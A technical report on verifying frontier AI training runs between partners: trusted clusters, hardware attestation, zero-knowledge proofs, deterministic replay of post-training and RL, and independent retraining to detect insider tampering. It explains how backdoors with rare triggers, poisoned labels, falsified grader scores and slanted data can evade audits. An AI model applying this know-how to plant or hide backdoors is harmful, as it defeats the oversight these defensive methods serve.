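*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted cluster" for states that want to check each other's AI projects. The auditor supplies, guards and operates the chips, so the trainer can't rig the replay. The trainer controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, checks that operators don't carry out storage devices, and may put the cluster in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. After an exact replay, only a hash or a yes-or-no answer has to leave the cluster.

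This would resolve most of the conflict between independence and secrecy, although an employee could still take a bribe. But an auditor who receives only a yes or no won't notice if the training code does something odd. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI model could inspect the code and data without exposing them.

The trusted cluster is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues list building small trusted clusters as remaining work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Both reports concern hostile states, but companies that already share a contract and a legal system might accept weaker safeguards, such as a locked facility with guards from two members.

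### Attestation by the hardware

Hardware attestation uses security features in chips to show what they ran. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. The chip then uses an internal private key to sign statements about the code and data it processed. Confidential Computing, which NVIDIA and several other companies have implemented or announced, is also meant to hide the data from whoever owns the machine. An auditor could use it to replay a stretch of training on a rented cluster without showing the cloud company the weights. The original cluster could also sign certificates during training, which might make a replay unnecessary.

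Existing efforts are much more modest. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that issues a limited kind of certificate, and a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Neither shows that a frontier training run could work this way.

The security record is also poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. An insider at the trainer might have physical access to the machines, which would make these weaknesses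 easier to exploit.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a separate security processor to each AI chip. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock if the two gave different outputs. As an illustration, they suppose that this duplication might raise overhead from 5% to 10%, but nobody has measured the actual increase.

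They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may require only one altered device, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

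A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer show that a computation followed the committed code and data without revealing either. The auditor can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes a great deal of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, the consortium's cluster would need about 137,000 years.

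Researchers have so far applied such proofs only to small pieces of training. One system took about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters, and the step changed only a LoRA add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for similar fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. Both systems replace the chips' floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which suit the mathematics of the proofs. They therefore prove a slightly different computation from the one accelerators normally perform in training.

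Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check the real floating-point arithmetic:

1. During training, the software publishes hashes of selected intermediate results, and a device owned by the auditor hashes the messages between servers.
2. The auditor later picks a step, and the trainer repeats it privately.
3. A proof program checks a random sample of the numbers against the published hashes and the rules of the chip's arithmetic.

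Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make it deterministic, and that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. The design depends on a kind of proof that, they say, no one has yet produced for the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

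The 2% to 10% also leaves out the work of producing the proofs. By their own figures, the proof for one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, while replaying a step of the consortium's larger model takes about 420. Checking a step by proof would therefore take the partners more GPU time than replaying it, but it would keep the weights and code private.

They would also get a weaker check against small changes. For most matrix multiplications, the program checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If a share q of the entries is wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

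(1 − q)^4,605

which is about 10⁻²⁰ when q is 1%. But one of the matrices in their example has about 34 million entries, and the program would catch a single altered entry only 0.014% of the time. An exact replay of the same step would catch it with certainty.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. A US executive order set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ until it was revoked in January 2025. The consortium's run exceeds both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that both regimes relied on developers' own reports, and that regulators have no technical means of checking them. By their description, neither regime measured compute from a training record that someone else could replay.

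Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe systems that future agreements could adopt, and Gensyn published OPEN-1B's record voluntarily. The consortium's members would therefore be unwise to count on an outside rule to give them access. Before the first training step, they have to settle their own contract, which should specify what the trainer records, how long the files must last, who may replay them and where, and who pays.

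## Re-running post-training from a shared base model

The consortium's pre-training run produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably follow instructions until it is post-trained. Members who can't afford to repeat the 100-day run could agree on one base checkpoint, identify it by its hash, and have a second member repeat every step after it.

### What repeating each stage requires

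Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, using the same kind of steps as pre-training, so the auditor needs the same kind of record. Xia and colleagues used such a record to replay fine-tuning exactly.

Post-training examples may take a lot of compute to reproduce, because they often come from another language model. Olmo 3 is an open family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimate that generating synthetic data for its post-training emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all its final training runs, including pre-training. An auditor who wants to repeat post-training with little compute therefore has to accept the existing synthetic data without regenerating it.

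Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. The Olmo 3 team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and trains the other copy to increase

m = [log p(better) − log p₀(better)] − [log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)]

Here p is an answer's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of m, so a falsified rating pushes the weights in the opposite direction. The auditor needs the pairs, their labels and order, and the frozen copy.

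In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training and a grader scores them, so the answers are not fixed in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding.

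According to the same report, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. In each of Olmo 3's post-training stages, more than 91% of the GPU-hours went to experiments and failed runs. Repeating only the final run therefore leaves out most of the work that led to it. As with abandoned branches in pre-training, the record should list the rejected candidates, because an insider could have selected the final model for a flaw they wanted.

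### How cheap post-training is

Post-training used to be a small addition to pre-training, and for some models it still is. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives about 4,000 GPU-hours for it. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, need much more:

| Model | GPU-hours before post-training | Post-training GPU-hours | Post-training's share |
|---|---|---|---|
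| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32 billion parameters | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 0.6% |
| EngGPT2 | about 235,000 | about 4,000 | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 7.9% |

The two Olmo models share a base model, and most of the difference between them comes from reinforcement learning. During that stage, the Think model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens and the Instruct model on 564 million. Counting both experiments and final runs, reinforcement learning took 17% of the GPU-hours used to train Olmo 3.

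Morrison and colleagues expect this share to keep growing as reasoning models become the default and agents produce longer sequences of actions. They also write that developers almost never report these costs. Public data therefore can't show how large the share is at a frontier company, where it may be well above Olmo 3's.

If post-training took the same share of the consortium's compute as it did for Olmo 3 Think, re-running it would take about 7.2 million accelerator-hours, or $32 million at Nebius's price of $4.50 an hour. With EngGPT2's proportions, it would cost about $6 million. Both figures are far below the $375 million needed to repeat pre-training, but $32 million is more than eight times the cost of replaying 1% of that run. For a developer that spent as much on post-training as on pre-training, re-running post-training would be no cheaper than repeating pre-training.

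### One step of reinforcement learning

A typical step has four parts:

1. A generation program runs the current model and produces several answers to each prompt.
2. A grader scores each answer. It may be a program that checks a number, a set of software tests, or another language model.
3. The training program compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt.
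4. It changes the weights to make the better answers more likely, and sends the new weights to the generation program.

One way to compare the answers, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* sets out in code, subtracts the average score of the other answers. The result is the answer's advantage. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each wrong one has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. In the simplest version, each answer then changes the weights by

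learning rate × advantage × gradient of log p(answer)

so the correct answers become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If an insider changes the second score from 0 to 1, the three answers marked correct each get an advantage of 1/3, and the remaining one gets −1. Training then favours a wrong answer, and the false score also changes how much the other three answers affect training.

### How a rounding difference changes the text

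Rounding noise makes the weights differ between a pre-training run and its repeat, but both runs still train on the same text. In reinforcement learning, noise can change the training data too, because the model generates each batch.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often text changes in this way. It asked a model with 235 billion parameters the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City".

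The cause was the number of requests the server handled at once. Each forward pass would have repeated exactly with the same batch, but a server groups whatever requests arrive together. A different batch size can make a kernel split its sums differently, which changes the last bits of every probability. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one ranks higher.

The longer an answer is, the more likely rounding is to change one of its tokens. Suppose rounding changes one token in 100,000. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, so about one answer in ten would contain a changed token, and everything after that token could differ. In a training step with 64 answers, the chance that all of them stay the same is about 0.2%. The changed answers get different scores, so the weights change differently and the next step starts from a different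 model.

### Making generation repeatable

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a solution using batch-invariant kernels, which produce the same bits for each answer regardless of how many others share its batch. Attention is the hardest case. An ordinary kernel may split 1,000 tokens of earlier text into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer pieces when it is busy. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size at, say, 256, so it always splits the text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

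Reinforcement learning normally picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the random choices must repeat too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, does this. It gives every candidate token i a total

log p(i) + g(i)

where g(i) is random-looking noise that a hash function computes from a seed, and it chooses the token with the highest total. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, whose logarithms are −0.51 and −0.92, and the noise is 0.20 for A and 0.70 for B. The totals are −0.31 and −0.22, so the program chooses B. Anyone with the same probabilities and seed makes the same choice.

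LMSYS combined this with deterministic training and ran reinforcement learning twice on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The two runs produced identical curves. Identical curves are weaker evidence than matching hashes of the final weights, but they suggest that a whole reinforcement-learning run can be reproduced. At that time the method worked only for dense models, and only when each copy ran on one or two GPUs.

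Batch invariance alone does not keep outputs identical when the model is split across a different number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to answer competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Ordinary software produced an average of 12 different answers per problem, and batch-invariant kernels alone produced about eight. Adding their tree-shaped order of additions reduced the number to one.

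### Making generation and training agree

Most developers use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and the two may give the same token different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in which the generation program wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". With the same weights, the training program's most likely token after "states" was a colon and a line break.

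Such differences are usually tiny, but they can ruin a run. The paper introduces VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and compares it with ordinary generation on a 30-billion-parameter model. With ordinary generation, the average training reward began to fall after step 280 and dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on a mathematics test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the test score reached 0.534. If a partner repeats a recipe and the run collapses, the cause may therefore be numerical differences rather than sabotage.

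Developers can also correct for the mismatch by limiting the influence of tokens on which the two programs disagree and by discarding some answers. In the paper's tests, a careful combination of these corrections came close to the VeXact run. An auditor repeating such a run would have to discard the same answers.

A replay doesn't strictly need the two programs' results to match. If each program repeats its own results exactly, the whole run repeats. LMSYS reported reproducible runs while still listing exact agreement between the programs as a future goal. But agreement makes training more stable, which gives developers their own reason to pursue it, and it would later help an auditor check logged answers.

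The published overhead of determinism varies widely. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source run in which generation and training matched exactly. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) fixed its random seeds but did not use strict determinism because of the expected slowdown.

| Source | What ran | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Generation, Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 62% (42 seconds instead of 26) |
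| LMSYS | Generation, Qwen3-8B | 34% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generation, Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | 22% to 63% |
| vLLM | Whole reinforcement-learning run, 1.7 billion parameters | 2.4 times as long |
| *Beyond Inference-Time Search* | Reinforcement learning on GH200 hardware, estimated | 3 to 5 times as long |

These are mostly early versions that their makers expect to speed up, and the last row is a guess. But generation accounts for most of the work in reinforcement learning, so slowing it down matters more than a slow kernel in pre-training. For the consortium, a 34% slowdown in generation would add about $10 million, compared with $7.5 million for a 2% slowdown in all of pre-training.

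Timing also makes large runs harder to reproduce. Waiting for every answer to finish before each update leaves many chips idle, which SemiAnalysis calls too wasteful at scale. Developers therefore generate and train at the same time, using answers from slightly older weights. Olmo 3's software replaced the weights while answers were still being written. Which weights produced a given token then depends on how fast each machine ran, so the trainer has to log the version used for every part of every answer. vLLM's test avoided this by alternating between generation and training on one machine, which vLLM says is uncommon in large runs.

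### Replaying logged answers or generating them again

If the trainer logs every answer and score, an auditor can treat them as ordinary training data and repeat only the weight updates. Measured in operations, the saving is small. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating the answers, one for comparing them with a reference model, and a full training pass for the update. A forward pass takes a third as many operations as a training pass, so generation accounts for 20% of the total.

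In measurements of Olmo 3 Think's post-training, however, generation used 87% of the energy. A model writes its answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, whereas training processes all the tokens together. If the consortium's costs divide the same way as Olmo 3's energy, replaying post-training from logged answers would cost about $4 million instead of $32 million.

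The cheaper replay takes the answers and scores on trust. An auditor can test more by running the grader and tools again on the logged answers, and more still by generating the answers afresh:

| What an insider changed | Repeating the weight updates | Running the grader and tools again | Generating everything again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, during an update | Mismatch | Not tested | Mismatch |
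| A score, after grading | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| A tool's output | Match | Mismatch, if the tool is repeatable | Mismatch, if the tool is repeatable |
| An answer, replaced with one the model never wrote | Match | Match | Mismatch |
| The grader's declared rules | Match | Match | Match |

In the last row the grader does what the record says, so someone has to read its code or examine how it scores.

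An auditor might detect a planted answer without regenerating everything. The auditor runs the logged answer through the model in a single pass to get the probabilities at every position, adds the seeded noise, and checks that each logged token has the highest total. This works only if the single pass reproduces the probabilities from generation bit for bit, so agreement between the two programs helps.

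The log also has to describe how the original software grouped the answers into batches, unless the kernels are batch-invariant. *ScaleRLT* (2026) tested this on looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times. When the replay used the original batches, schedule and kernel, the recomputed probabilities matched bit for bit in all 167 test settings. They never matched with a different kernel, even though both kernels had chosen the same tokens in every pair compared. They also didn't match when the model had generated answers in batches but the replay ran them one at a time.

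Graders and tools differ in how easily an auditor can run them again. A program that checks a number gives the same score every time. A language model acting as grader needs deterministic generation to do the same, and it adds compute. *Thomson* (2026) reports that 32 GPUs were dedicated to grading throughout each reinforcement-learning stage. Coding tasks usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the trainer can save and the auditor can restore. Live web search results can't be restored because the pages change, so the trainer has to log them, and the auditor can't fully check that log.

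Human ratings are the hardest to check. The auditor can confirm that the scores used in training match the raters' signed submissions, which would expose changes made afterwards. But this wouldn't catch an insider who bribed a rater or wrote the submissions. If someone falsified 50 of 100,000 ratings and a second panel rated a random 1,000 again, the chance that the sample included any false ratings would be about 39%. Raters also disagree honestly, so a single reversed judgement wouldn't stand out. A second panel is more likely to detect a pattern, such as ratings that consistently favour one company's products.

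### How close two honest runs come

Post-training runs that start from the same base model can produce matching or very different results, depending on the software. LMSYS's two runs used the same seed, and their results matched. In the VeXact experiments, three versions of a run started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and used the same training data. The reward stayed around 0.93 with exact generation, but with ordinary generation it dropped to about 0.4 in one version and almost to zero in another. These two versions used different programs to supply the old probabilities that the update rule needs.

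Seeds mattered less than the software in these tests. Runs with three different seeds all stayed stable with exact generation. But three seeds are too few to estimate how much final scores would vary, and nearly all the tests concerned mathematics.

Some of the measured difference between two finished models can also come from how the models are run during evaluation. Zhang and colleagues found that running Qwen3-8B on a different number of GPUs changed its accuracy on a mathematics competition by more than 4%. If the partners compare two post-trained models by their scores, they should therefore run both on the same deterministic set-up.

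In each of these experiments, one team repeated its own recipe with largely the same code. A second team rebuilding the recipe from a written description would probably produce a model that differs more from the original, and an insider's change would be harder to distinguish from an ordinary difference in implementation.

### What a second post-training leaves in the base

A clean second post-training run does not repeat anything done before the base checkpoint. For Olmo 3 Think, those earlier stages took 92% of the GPU-hours in the final run. If an insider planted a backdoor during pre-training, both post-trained models start with it.

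Post-training may not remove a backdoor in the shared base model either. If the backdoor responds only to a phrase that appears in none of the training prompts, the model never misbehaves during training, so training never penalises the hidden behaviour. Other updates might weaken it by accident, but the partners can't rely on that. The two models could then agree closely in every test and still share the backdoor.

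A second post-training with separately chosen data can still help trace the source of a problem that someone has already found. If the suspicious behaviour appears in both models, the base is the most likely source, provided the two teams didn't share post-training data. If it appears only in the first model, the first team's post-training probably introduced it, although the second team's post-training might have removed behaviour that was already in the base.

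The partners also have to decide which checkpoint counts as the base. The base that Olmo 3's two models share already includes a round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. An auditor who started from a similar checkpoint would leave that round unchecked. The consortium should start the replay from the last pre-training checkpoint and check its hash against the pre-training record, so that nobody can alter the base unnoticed between the two phases.

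The replay should also include any later conversion of the weights, such as quantization (storing them in fewer bits), because conversion can change the model's behaviour. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) argues that checks on the full-precision model don't certify the converted one.

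## Independent retraining as a comparison between models

A second round of post-training leaves in place anything that an insider planted in the base model. A second team can avoid this only by training another base model, at roughly the cost of the original run. The partners then look for differences between the two models' behaviour that training without tampering wouldn't explain.

### What the second run changes

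The second team could keep the original data and code and change only the random seed, or it could change everything. Either way, the new model leaves out any direct edit to the original weights, because training starts again from random values. Other tampering disappears only if the second team replaces whatever carried it:

| Change | What the second model avoids | What it can inherit |
|---|---|---|
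| Seed | A seed picked for its effect on the model | Planted data, altered code, a compromised library |
| Code | Changes to the first team's training code | Planted data, a compromised library that both versions call |
| Team | Anything the insider did by hand during the run | Anything already in the data or code that the new team receives |
| Data | Documents planted in the first team's collection | Altered code, documents planted in a public source that both teams use |
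| Hardware | Tampered firmware, and faults in one vendor's chips or closed libraries | Planted data, altered code |

Changing only the seed is the easiest to organise, but it removes very little. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) trained an image classifier with three different seeds on labels altered to plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked on an average of 99.7% of images containing the trigger, and the three runs hardly differed.

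The partners can combine several changes. If the second team used its own code and data and another vendor's chips, the two teams would share only what both took from outside, such as web pages and open-source libraries.

### What the auditor can compare

The auditor can compare how well the two models predict the same held-out text, both during training and at the end. If the models split text into tokens differently, the auditor must first convert the results to a common unit, such as loss per word. The auditor can also compare benchmark scores and answers to the same prompts, which need no conversion as long as both models run on the same set-up. Comparing the weights directly is no use, because two networks can behave identically even if their hidden units are in a different order.

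Internal representations, the values a model computes between its input and its output, take more work to compare. One model's units don't correspond to the other's, so the auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, on each model's representations and compares what the probes can detect. For example, a probe might predict a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment. This comparison covers only the properties that the auditor thought to test.

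### How much honest runs differ

Researchers have measured normal variation by training the same model with many random seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT-Base, an early language model, each trained with different starting weights and data order, and a statistical method for including seed variation in a result's uncertainty. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended this to text-generating models, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

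Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds in all but two of the 50 PolyPythias runs. Both exceptions had loss spikes during training, so an unusual score can come from an accident. Probes for seven linguistic properties also gave similar results across seeds.

Individual answers varied much more. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

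κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two tests with four options per question, κ ended at about 0.5. If the models choose each option equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Two honest runs would therefore give different answers to more than a third of the questions while getting similar scores. These were small models that often guessed, and models that know most of the answers should agree more often.

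Averaging over many tests hides much of the variation between training runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of one model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with eight seeds and found that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when every run used the same data in the same order.

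The loss varies less between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model, or about 0.8% in the typical probability of the correct next token. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. An auditor could easily spot tampering that raised the loss by 0.1, but few insiders would need to raise it that much.

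The differences between honest runs are also uneven. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a token. If one model splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens and the other splits it 80% to 20%, the divergence is about 0.04. It is zero if their probabilities are identical.

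Larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed most on frequent words and ended further apart on rare words than they were before training. This is a problem for an auditor because an insider is likely to choose a rare word or phrase as a trigger. The trend with size is encouraging for frontier models, but the consortium's model is more than 2,000 times larger than the largest one Fehlauer and colleagues tested.

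### Detecting a political slant

Suppose an insider changes the training data so that the consortium's model favours one party. The auditor gives both models questions that ask them to choose between two parties' positions. The untampered model chooses party A half the time (p = 0.50), and the tampered one does so 55% of the time (q = 0.55). To detect the difference 90% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, the auditor needs about

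n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

questions for each model, or about 2,100. A shift of ten points would need about 500 questions, and a shift of one point about 52,000. Any partner could afford these tests.

However, the formula assumes that two honest models would favour party A equally often. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this kind of assumption by repeating the same fine-tuning recipe with new seeds. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote, and asking more questions does not reduce this variation.

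Suppose honest runs of the consortium's model differ in their preference for party A with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between two honest models then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points, and asking more questions would not reduce it. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor must ignore gaps below about 5.5 points, and would detect the 5-point slant only about 42% of the time. The auditor could instead compare the suspect model with the average of many honest retrainings, though the partners could hardly afford them. This would raise the detection rate to about 70% at most, because the suspect model is still only one run.

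The 2-point spread is invented, and the partners would have to measure the real one, perhaps on smaller models. The nearest published comparison may be gender bias, where van der Wal and colleagues found that scores varied widely between seeds. They blame unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias, and a test of political slant could have the same weakness.

Even a clear difference between the models wouldn't show which one is slanted, or whether anyone intended the slant. If the second team collected its own data, an honest choice of newspapers could shift the answers by several points. If it reused the first team's data, both models may have the same slant, and the comparison would then show no gap. Making the second run more independent therefore reduces the chance that it repeats the tampering, but also adds more differences that have nothing to do with tampering.

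### Searching for a rare trigger

A backdoor with a rare trigger barely changes a model's average scores. If the trigger appears in one in ten million ordinary prompts, the backdoor can change the average score on them by at most 0.00001 percentage points. The auditor can detect it only by including the trigger in a prompt and noticing its effect on the response.

If a fraction r of prompts contains the trigger, an auditor needs about 2.3/r prompts for a 90% chance of including it at least once. Suppose the trigger is two particular tokens in a row, the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the auditor writes prompts of 1,000 random tokens. Then r is about 1,000/100,000², or one in ten million, and the auditor needs 23 million prompts. For a three-token trigger, the auditor needs 2.3 trillion prompts, which contain more than 100 times as many tokens as the consortium's training data.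 Real text isn't random, but an insider can choose trigger words that almost never occur together in it.

The auditor also has to recognise the triggered answer. If untampered models disagree on 1% of the 23 million prompts, the auditor would have to examine about 230,000 disagreements, of which perhaps only one or two come from the backdoor.

An auditor can still use a clean second model as a reference for other methods. Dey and Islam describe earlier work on images that recovered faint triggers by comparing which parts of a picture a suspect model and a trusted one relied on. But the auditor needs good reason to trust the reference model.

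### Cleaning the data and training again

Dey and Islam used retraining to test whether deleting suspicious data removes a backdoor. They trained ResNet-32, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The FLIP attack they studied altered 1,500 labels but none of the pictures. The resulting classifier classified trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covered the picture.

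In this case, comparing averages would have raised suspicion. The attack reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.6% to 89.5%, while runs that differed only in seed varied by about 0.35 points. But this attack altered 3% of all the labels, and one that needed a much smaller share of the data might not visibly reduce accuracy.

The audit with the best results worked as follows:

1. DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels, turned each picture into a list of numbers.
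2. The software averaged the lists for each class, leaving out the least typical pictures.
3. It flagged pictures that were closer to another class's average than to their own.
4. Dey and Islam deleted the most suspicious pictures and trained the classifier again.

For trucks and deer, deleting 6% of the pictures reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. When the attack made the classifier mistake dogs for cats, a similar deletion reduced the success rate only from 94.7% to 24.3%.

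The choice of model for examining the data mattered a great deal. A simpler check, which compares each picture's label with those of similar pictures, scored 0.967 on dogs and cats with DINOv2's representations but only 0.546 with the poisoned classifier's own, where 0.5 is chance. The poisoned classifier had learned to fit the false labels, so its representations no longer showed them as unusual.

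Good detection scores did not always lead to a clean model. On dogs and cats, a standard method for finding wrong labels scored 0.959 and the best audit scored 0.951. After retraining, however, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time with the standard method and 26% with the audit. Retraining was therefore the only reliable test of the clean-up. But Dey and Islam point out that retraining without an audit takes a full run and gives no evidence about which labels were bad.

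The partners can't simply repeat this procedure on a frontier model. Training the classifier took about 56 minutes on one GPU, so Dey and Islam could try many deletions, whereas each attempt would occupy the consortium's cluster for 100 days. The partners could train small models with and without the suspicious documents, but a small model might not learn a backdoor that a large one does.

The method also needs labels to compare with a separate model's predictions. Pre-training text has none, so the closest equivalents are the ratings and example answers used in post-training. DINOv2 already recognised pictures like these very well, and a text model good enough to check frontier training data would probably have been trained on much of the same web data. Dey and Islam tested only one dataset and one architecture, and an attacker who knew how the best audit worked could hide nearly all the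 false labels from it.

### When independent programs fail together

The partners could run both models side by side and stop when their outputs differ, instead of searching for a trigger in advance. If only one model has the backdoor, the outputs should differ when the attacker triggers it. This comparison would work best for narrow decisions, such as whether to approve a payment, because even two untampered models rarely write the same text.

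Engineers have long used this idea, called N-version programming, for ordinary software. Two separate programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. The protection depends on the programs not failing in the same way at the same time.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 in all were correct more than 99.9% of the time.

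If failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed together.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can fail after rounding. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard enough to lead different people to the same error.

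Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's task was small, its testing inadequate and its development rules too loose. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and that their critics hadn't tested for this. A NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

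Redundancy is still useful when some failures are shared. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and groups of three on 0.004%.

Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original task to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. They found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

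*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. By analogy, a second training run may gain more from using different data than from rewriting the same recipe in new code.

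It is less clear how much of the problem comes from giving everyone the same specification. Ron and colleagues traced many joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, while Knight and Leveson did not think it had caused the shared faults in their experiment. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, also raises the possibility that a shared specification contributes, but its author knows of no published study that tests this.

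### Teams that share web data and libraries

These experiments concern honest mistakes, so they don't count against retraining as a defence against a single insider. If the insider plants a backdoor in one team's private data, another team is very unlikely to create the same one by accident. Shared failures matter more when the flaw comes from something both teams use.

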